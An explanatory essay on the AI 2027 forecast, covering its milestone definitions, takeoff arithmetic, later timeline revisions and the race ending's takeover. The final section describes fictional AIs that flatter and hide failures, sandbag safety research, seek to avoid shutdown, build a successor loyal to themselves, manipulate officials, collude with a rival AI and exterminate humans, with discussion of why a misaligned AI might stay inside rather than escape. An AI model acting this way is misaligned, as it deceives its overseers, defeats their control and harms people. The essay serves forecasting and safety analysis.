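# The dated AI takeover in AI 2027's race ending, and how its authors have since revised their forecasts

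## What AI 2027 is and how to read its dates

*AI 2027* is a forecast of AI development, written as a dated story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, an American company automates its own research during 2027, and by December it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI it has good reason to distrust, and in mid-2030 a successor of that AI kills nearly all humans.

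The authors have since revised their forecasts of when AI will reach several of the capabilities in the story. The revisions are easy to misread, partly because the forecasts are for capabilities rather than the takeover, and partly because the authors have used several kinds of date and changed their milestones.

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The team says his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, got many things wrong but foresaw export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 and later concentrated on forecasting when the key capabilities would arrive. Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024 and worked on every part of the story. Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power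 and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They started with the period up to mid-2025, continued to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in roles, informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it. To avoid pointing at any real firm, the authors invented OpenBrain, the leading American company, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, its Chinese competitor, stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

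The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. The "slowdown" ending branches off in October 2027, when a committee of company and government people votes on whether to keep using the suspect AI. Lifland told Filan that the team added this ending because they wanted to work out what success would require, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity had more than a few months to spare, but could not produce one they found realistic.

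AI 2027's story is not at all likely to come true in its details, and its authors never claimed otherwise. On AXRP, Lifland described a trade-off between being specific and being right. For example, the team had to give the AIs a particular set of goals, and he recalls putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the set they chose. Picking the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event leaves it out, yet it has about an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years. So the authors aimed to get the broad points right (the timing, the misalignment, the government's involvement) and filled in the rest with guesses.

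### The milestones

Four capability milestones carry the dates of 2027.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
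| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

Three of the four concern AI research, because the authors expect it to be the source of the decisive acceleration. Once AI does the coding, research goes faster, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. They call the period from automated coding to superintelligence the takeoff.

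In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, whose stricter definitions replaced words like "vastly" with quantities. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) places an SIAR twice as far above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median one, measured in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, an SIAR is nine above the median. The definition of ASI applies a similar rule to virtually all cognitive tasks. The model also adds a milestone for general ability, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. When Kokotajlo and Lifland list their past forecasts for artificial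 general intelligence (AGI), they mean roughly TED-AI.

Since that model, the group has also changed its headline milestone and has mostly forecast the automated coder (AC) instead of the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

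AC is an easier target than SC. At a company with 100 coders, an AC running on 5% of the company's computing power has to do as much work as those coders would without any AI help. An SC has to match 3,000 coders, 30 for each human, all as good as the company's best and 30 times faster. On any given path of progress, the AC therefore comes first, so comparing the SC date of March 2027 with a later AC date understates how far the forecast has slipped. SAR dates have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the new definition requires only matching the productivity of the best human researchers, while the old one also required the extra speed and copies.

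### Time horizon, progress multiplier, effective compute

An AI's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, collects tasks, times skilled people on them (or estimates the time), and checks how often an AI succeeds. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to them to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI itself takes. The same AI's 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the AI to succeed more often, so forecasters who rely on a time horizon have to specify which of the two they are using.

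The progress multiplier, which the group's later posts call AI research uplift, is the speed of AI software research with AI help divided by its speed without. In early 2026 of the story, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, and AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to those and the other half to more computing power. When the multiplier reaches 10 in the story, overall progress is therefore only about five times faster. The multiplier is also a relative speed, so limits still apply. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten more years of work on a problem, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

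Effective compute combines those two sources of progress into a single number by multiplying the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and its new algorithms need a quarter as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown fortyfold.

The authors' models plot time horizons against effective compute. Lifland explained on AXRP that a trend plotted against calendar time assumes the inputs keep growing at the same rate. Investment in chips cannot keep multiplying forever, and a slowdown would bend the trend down, while AI that does AI research would bend it up.

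### One forecast, three dates

Even for a single milestone, "when do they expect it?" can have several correct answers. For example, a hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2026 is unsure how long the remaining research will take, and also thinks that a chip shortage might add four years.

| Research takes | No shortage (60%) | Shortage (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| One year (40%) | 2027: 24% | 2031: 16% |
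| Two years (25%) | 2028: 15% | 2032: 10% |
| Three years (35%) | 2029: 21% | 2033: 14% |

The most likely year, called the modal year, is 2027. But the forecaster gives it only a 24% chance, and so thinks the milestone is about three times as likely to arrive later. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The cumulative chance is 24% by the end of 2027, 39% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029.

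A third date comes from setting every uncertain quantity to its median and running the model once. The median research time is two years, and the median delay from a shortage is zero because the chance of a shortage is only 40%. That run gives 2028, which is earlier than the true median because it ignores the possible delay. In another model, the same method could give a date later than the true median.

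Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but decades late. The effect also grows with the number of uncertain quantities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the December 2025 model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one of them, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project finds the model's median by running it many times with different draws of the parameters. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that this median sometimes differs significantly from the result of a single run with every parameter set to its median.

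The authors' own forecasts, which they call "all-things-considered", adjust their model's output for whatever they think the model leaves out. In April 2025, for instance, two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030.

### What the year 2027 meant

On 22 November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its foreword stating that its authors do not know exactly when AGI will be built. According to the note, 2027 was their modal year when the scenario was published, and their medians were "somewhat longer".

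Lifland has explained why the date in the title differs from the team's median forecasts. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. They kept the original timeline because moving it back a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. The date was therefore a serious forecast but also partly a leftover from an earlier draft, and it does not commit anyone on the team to the claim that superintelligence would probably exist by the end of 2027.

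When the new model appeared, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and several other papers ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that these articles compared the old modal year with the new model's result at median parameters. In the invented forecast above, that mistake produces a one-year delay, from 2027 to 2028, although the forecaster has not changed any numbers. The complaint is fair, though the group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The group had moved its medians later, but the articles got the size of the move wrong and compared a model's output with a human judgement.

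The original text had contained warnings from the start. In a box at the end of 2026 the authors explain that their forecast up to that point rests largely on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that it is substantially more grounded than what follows. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, and the trends themselves begin to shift. They call the pace of 2027, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, roughly their median guess, and consider it plausible that this could go up to about five times slower or faster. For a change that takes about a year in the story, that means anything from ten weeks to five years. (The guess concerns how long the change takes once it is under way. The foreword's medians concern when the milestones arrive, so a takeoff at exactly the story's pace could still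 begin years late.)

AI 2027 gives a second warning at October 2027, just before the endings split. The authors write that from this point on they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger player. The entire takeover comes after that warning, and its mid-2030 date is the least grounded of the dates discussed here.

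### Where the dates lead

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's latest AI, despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and by the end of 2027 senior officials are coming to rely on Agent-5 for advice. During 2028 Agent-5 takes over more and more of the economy and the military and directs a growing number of robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces both of them with a single system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all of humanity but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to hunt down the few survivors.

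## From superhuman coder to superintelligence, March to December 2027

In the race ending, OpenBrain takes nine months to go from an AI that can do all the company's coding to one that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. The dates depend on how much each AI speeds up work on the next one, and on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### The nine months in the story

In January 2027, OpenBrain's best AI is Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. It designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but its research taste, or judgment about which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff.

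With thousands of Agent-2 copies at work, OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs. One lets an AI reason in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words. The other is a training loop in which the company uses a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers from an AI, trains a new version to produce such answers with less, and starts again with the new version. Together, these breakthroughs produce Agent-3, a superhuman coder (SC), in March.

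| Month of 2027 | Best AI | Copies | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 |
| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 |
| August | Agent-3 | – | 25 |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 |
| November | Agent-5 | 400,000 | – |

The March copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. But they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress and, according to a note in *AI 2027*, only double the pace of AI progress overall. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because research taste has proved hard to train.

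By June OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. It spends 6% of its computing power on running Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. Most of its human staff have nothing useful left to do. The best researchers still contribute, and the research would go half as fast without any humans. OpenBrain's supply of chips is growing no faster than before, so it decides against new giant training runs and keeps training its existing AI.

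Even at human speed, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In September, 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each does about a year of thinking every week. After the October vote to keep using it, Agent-4 works out how its own network operates and rewrites much of it as readable code. The result is Agent-5, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Agent-5 has had no special training in other fields but can quickly teach itself to outperform the experts in them. The scenario's milestone table puts full superintelligence (ASI) in December.

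The table dates the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to August, but in the story Agent-4 first appears in the September chapter, whose title describes it as "the Superhuman AI Researcher". In the August chapter, Agent-4 is still a plan that Chinese spies have obtained. The multipliers fit August better, because AI 2027's separate takeoff forecast gives an SAR a multiplier of 25. The difference of about a month is small compared with the uncertainty in these dates.

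### A century of research in nine months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. They also assume that OpenBrain gets no additional computing power for training, which makes the forecast more cautious than the story in that respect.

AI 2027 uses the same method to estimate the time between each milestone and the next. It first estimates how long human researchers would need with the same chips and no help from AI. It then estimates the progress multiplier at each of the two milestones, assumes it rises from the first value to the second, and calculates how much calendar time the work would take.

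| Gap | Humans alone: median (80% range) | Multiplier | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

On these figures, AI compresses 118 years of human research into about nine months.

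The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. The multiplier grows exponentially with progress, so equal steps across the gap raise it by equal factors. Call the multipliers at the two ends m1 and m2. After a fraction p of the gap, the multiplier is m1 × (m2/m1)^p. If the whole gap would take humans T years, a small step of size dp takes T × dp years of human work, and that amount divided by the current multiplier in calendar time. Adding up all the steps gives

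T × (1/m1 − 1/m2) / ln(m2/m1).

For the gap from SC to SAR, T is 4 years, m1 is 5 and m2 is 25. The result is 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.40 years, which is a little under five months and lands in August. The first half of the gap takes 3.3 months and the second half only 1.5, because by the halfway point the multiplier has already reached 11. (The story's own multiplier for March is 4 instead of 5, and starting from there stretches the gap to five and a half months.)

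Kokotajlo and Lifland report 0.3 years for this gap instead of 0.4 because they include a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34. The same adjustment reproduces their figure of 0.95 years for the 90th percentile, the slow end of the forecast. For the other two gaps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, as in the table.

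The 80% range for the gap from SAR to SIAR is published as 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6, because 380 years of human research should shrink to about six and the forecast range for the arrival of an SIAR ends in 2034.

The three medians add up to 0.76 years, so a takeoff in which every gap takes its median time ends in December 2027, as in the story. But the authors' median date for ASI is April 2028, a few months later than in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Their median is later because the forecast for each gap is skewed toward longer times, and one slow gap delays everything after it. They say they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates, and that they find those dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

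Even that wide range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation treats each one as a known number, although one of their methods gives a 90% range of 8 to 139 for the SAR multiplier. Halving all the multipliers would double all the calendar times, turning nine months into a year and a half.

The authors also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch about the first two gaps. Four gave a combined forecast of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three gave one year for the second. These forecasts would move the SIAR from November 2027 to roughly autumn 2028. The three estimated that humans would take 11.5 years to cross the second gap without AI's help, while the authors estimated 19. Taken at face value, the forecasters' medians imply an average multiplier of about 12 for that gap, and the authors' medians imply more than 60. The forecasters disagreed with the authors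 more about how much AI would speed up the research than about how hard the research is.

### Why so much labour gains so little

The multipliers are far smaller than the growth in labour, because research needs experiments and experiments need chips. A superhuman coder is by definition 30 times faster than the best human, and there are many copies of it, so Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding goes about 100 times faster. But running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next barely speed up.

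AI 2027 estimates how much faster a company could do research with the same chips if code could be written almost instantly. If a company today gave its best project all of its computing power instead of a fifth, the project might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant code, it could go almost five times faster. AI 2027 estimates that being able to shift computing power this way speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It multiplies this by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more at once. It then takes off up to a fifth because identical copies of the AI share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which it rounds down to 5.

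When they extended this method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417. They rejected that as too high and relied on surveys instead, but they accept that the failure also counts against the estimate of 5.

In one calculation, AI 2027 assumes that every researcher at OpenBrain works 30 times faster while the number of chips stays the same, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. AI 2027 lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work depends more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 22% gives a net speedup of about 7. (The formula in the footnote gives 26%, for a speedup of nearly 8.) AI 2027 then multiplied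 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best one, and reduced the result to 26 for lack of diversity.

The other calculation started from an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. The calculation doubled that average, because it covered only algorithmic progress, and applied the same factor of 2.5, which gave 24.

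The authors were surprised that the two results were so close, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the factor of 2.5, which comes from one survey of eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The authors describe several inputs as guesses, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

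### What the later multipliers rest on

Once computing power limits the research, adding workers helps less and less, so the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 have to come mostly from better research taste. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, research goes twice as fast on the same chips.

The eight friends estimated that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed entirely with its median researchers. They attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. An SIAR is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so AI 2027 multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. For ASI it multiplied by another 8, based on less evidence.

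This only works if research taste can go far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times better than that of the top humans, mainly because the gaps between good, very good and outstanding researchers do not seem to shrink towards the top, as they would near a ceiling. They also point to known inefficiencies in the human brain. The first argument gives some reason to expect that AIs can beat the best human researchers, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so by a factor of 10 or 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning highly speculative.

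METR also treats research taste as decisive for the speed of takeoff. Its simpler model does not separate taste from software engineering, so METR does not use the model to forecast what happens after AI research is automated. METR says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

### What each gap needs

To get from March to August, OpenBrain has to train research taste. This is harder than training coding skill, because tests can check a program but it may take months to find out whether a research idea is good. In the story, OpenBrain gives teams of Agent-3 copies a few hundred chips and a research challenge, and scores them on how impressive their results are.

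AI 2027 splits its forecast for this gap into three cases. In the first, given a 15% chance, the first superhuman coder already has the missing skills. In the second, given 55%, the AI lacks only the right training environments. Humans would take about two years to build these if they need no more computing power than the coder's did, and about five if they do. In the third, given 30%, the gap is a scientific problem, for example if research requires learning from much less data than current methods need. The guess for solving that is about five years of human work, or 15 at the slow end. In calendar time, two years of human work become 2.4 months, five years become six months, and 15 years become a year and a half. The August date therefore holds if OpenBrain only has to build training environments, but not if the scientific problem is a hard one.

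The November date depends on the returns to research not falling too fast. The authors assume that AI reaches the level of OpenBrain's median researcher after ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that humans would need five more years to reach an SAR. Total research effort therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. An SIAR is twice as far above an SAR as an SAR is above the median researcher, so total effort must then grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, or 2.25. This brings the total to about 34 years, 19 more than an SAR requires.

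This result depends heavily on the guess of five years. If humans needed ten years to get from the median researcher to an SAR, effort would double over that step and have to quadruple over the next, from 20 years to 80. The second gap would then take 60 years of human research instead of 19, and 11 months of calendar time instead of under four.

To reach superintelligence by December, OpenBrain's AI must also carry its skill at AI research over to every other cognitive task, which the authors think takes about half as much progress as going from SAR to SIAR. And it must not hit a limit on what software can do with a fixed number of chips. The forecast's upper end of a million years, which even an ASI-level multiplier cannot shorten to a human lifetime, allows for the possibility that such software progress slows dramatically. The authors think that figure is probably too high, but they did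 not rule it out.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

A common objection to multipliers this large relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If part of a job takes 10% of the time and can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. By this logic, a multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of today's research work continues at its old speed, and a multiplier of 250 only if at most 0.4% does.

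Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes the job stays the same. If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI does not speed that up, the law caps the gain at a factor of two. But if AI chooses much better experiments, the same amount of slow work yields more progress, and the gain can exceed two. This is a good reply to the strict version of the objection, but it makes the forecast depend even more on superhuman research taste.

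The LessWrong essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from this objection. In the discussion there, one participant was startled that a superhuman AI researcher might have to beat humans at basically everything except vision, and asked which activities count. The reply was that the milestone covers everything that any researcher or engineer at an AI company now does to make AIs better at AI research.

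Because the definition is so broad, an AI held up by one difficult task is not yet an SAR, and the time needed to master that task counts toward the human-only estimate of four years. A critic who expects many such tasks should reject that estimate before rejecting the multiplier.

Another objection is that AI research may not speed itself up enough to keep accelerating. Economists and forecasters often describe this with a number, r, which is how many times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Suppose r is 2 and AIs do all the research. Doubling the total effort then makes the AIs' labour four times as valuable. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, but with four times the labour it takes half as long, and the one after that is faster still. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, progress slows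 even though AIs are doing the work.

The guesses in *Takeoff Forecast* imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and had lowered it to 1.2 by the time Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote. They disagree mostly about how to measure progress in algorithms. Davidson mainly looks at how much less computing power 2025 algorithms need to match the AIs of 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider the computing power that 2015 algorithms would need to match the AIs of 2025. It could be astronomical, or no amount might be enough, just as the world chess champion could study for a billion years without catching the best chess program. Davidson doubles his r to allow for this, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too little. They may be right, but they concede that such gains are harder to measure, and their r of 4 is a by-product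 of their other guesses.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, are more sceptical. They argue that r is probably near or below 1 once one counts the experiments and data that research needs. Even if r starts above 1, they expect it to fall before efficiency has improved tenfold. They also think AI research demands such broad abilities that AI may take over ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that AI research needs broad abilities, but expect it to be automated early because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, have plenty of data about it, and need no robots for it.

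### Evidence from 2026

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts calls the speedup of AI research the most important component of the forecast. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project assumes a smaller speedup than it previously did for the period before AI takes over all the coding.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports of large gains from AI. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly 4, and the company also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

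These numbers aren't directly comparable with the story's multipliers, so they don't show that the takeoff has begun. The productivity figures are self-reports, and more lines of code need not mean more progress. *Takeoff Forecast* converts a hundredfold gain in coding speed into only a fivefold gain in research, so a fourfold gain for individual engineers would speed up research as a whole by much less.

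Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The story's takeoff has to meet nearly the same condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

1. On past evidence, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms raises an AI's score by about seven points.
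2. More capable AIs make researchers more productive, which is like adding research effort.
3. In recent years efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the authors assume that a tripling of one takes a tripling of the other.
4. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven points of capability triple the effective research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

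Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, the authors estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points do not quite double the research effort, and the loop alone would not sustain itself. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger, and they do not rule one out in the near future.

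That is the best estimate among the sources discussed here, but a rough one. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that number in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would clear. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AIs for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher than 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budgets goes to running these AIs, so the question remains open.

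The estimate counts against the idea that current progress already shows the self-sustaining acceleration that the story depends on in the second half of 2027. But a weak loop in 2026 does not refute a forecast about what happens after a superhuman coder exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the acceleration to come later, when AIs also have good research taste.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, AIs generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. One study they cite found that reviewers rated AIs' research ideas highly, but another found weaknesses in the AIs' taste and execution.

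It is also unclear how far extra labour can stand in for experiments, a question *Takeoff Forecast* had to settle with a poll of six people. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model, and 10% on final training runs. An analysis of past data was inconclusive about whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

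Even a real acceleration could stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the training process but not others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times cheaper, and further improvements to that process can never make it more than two times cheaper. AI will probably help most where results are quick to check, such as making code run faster, and some of those gains have hard limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Better research taste avoids this problem only if it extends to the parts that are slow and expensive to test.

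The last month of the story's takeoff is also open to question, because an AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other skills, many of which depend on data that better algorithms do not supply. OpenBrain could then have its superintelligent AI researcher in November and still be far from an AI that outdoes humans at politics, military planning or running an economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the skills to transfer, but their figure for how much extra progress this would take is a guess, and Cunningham and colleagues have no measurement that would settle the question.

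## From superintelligence to takeover, late 2027 to mid-2030

Up to December 2027, the dates in the race ending depend mostly on how fast AI research progresses. After that, they depend on the superintelligence's goals, how much power people hand to it, and how quickly it can build factories and robots.

### OpenBrain loses control of its AI

The trouble starts with how OpenBrain trains its AIs. A document called the Spec sets out the goals and rules they are supposed to follow, but most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. Where answers are hard to check, the training rewards claims that only look honest as much as claims that are honest.

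Agent-2, OpenBrain's best AI at the start of 2027, is still mostly aligned, meaning it has roughly the goals its makers intended. Agent-3 flatters people and covers up its failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to work against the company to achieve them. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. *AI 2027* sums up its goals as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

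OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but no proof. Agent-3's tests show that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its network, which suggests it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team's experiments on AIs it deliberately misaligned suggest that the company's methods could neither fix nor reliably detect this kind of misalignment. Skeptics point out that the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it on secure servers.

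The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the White House responds by setting up the joint committee that votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then adjusts the Spec and does a little retraining, which removes the warning signs but leaves Agent-4 misaligned.

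Agent-4's main task is now to design Agent-5, and it has the same problem with its successor that OpenBrain had with Agent-4. It also has conflicting goals and isn't sure which it would want to pass on. It puts off that question and builds Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested to Lifland that it may seem too convenient for Agent-4 to succeed at alignment on its first attempt when humans had failed. Lifland agreed that if alignment is hard for humans, it is probably somewhat hard for AIs too. He gave some reasons it might be easier for an AI, but accepted that not all of them apply in this scenario. He was most confident that Agent-4 would have the advantage of greater effort. He guessed that, after adjusting for quality, Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers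 would.

Agent-4 also never tries to escape, though many people expect a misaligned AI to do so. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs that stayed, because the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips. People might also notice the escape and unite against the AI. An AI that stays can end up advising the company and then the government. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for an AI that cannot pass on its goals and expects the company to replace it anyway.

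OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-2 and Agent-3 still monitor it but are too weak to understand what it does, and the third monitor, Agent-4, is on its side. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics, and the committee sees many reasons to trust it and no reason to stop it. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President, with OpenBrain's encouragement, turns the offer down. By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day doing so.

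### The robot economy and the deal

By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. Officials still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept its recommendations. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and many people lose their jobs. Few of them mind, because Agent-5 manages the change well and the government shares the proceeds generously. Safety researchers who predicted disaster are now ridiculed.

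Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. The two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then warns its own country's military about the terrifying weapons the other country is building, and each military gives its AI a larger role.

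To build weapons faster, both countries create special economic zones, where AI does the planning and governments waive most regulations. Human workers build the first factories under Agent-5's instructions. Most of the output goes into more factories, and the rest goes to consumers and the military. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time.

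AI 2027 supports this rate with a few comparisons. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, but a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and many plants and insects double their numbers within weeks. During the Second World War, countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and the authors expect a superintelligence to manage a similar conversion faster. They put the resulting speedup in growth at about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which cuts the doubling time from twenty years to about eight months.

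Even that rate looks too slow for what the story describes next. If robot production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the factories make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or one for about every 250 people. If it doubles every six months, they make about 60 million. Yet by early 2030 in the story, the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean. Growth would have to speed up a lot more during 2029 to reach that point. The authors do think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or less, but the comparison with car factories doesn't support growth that fast.

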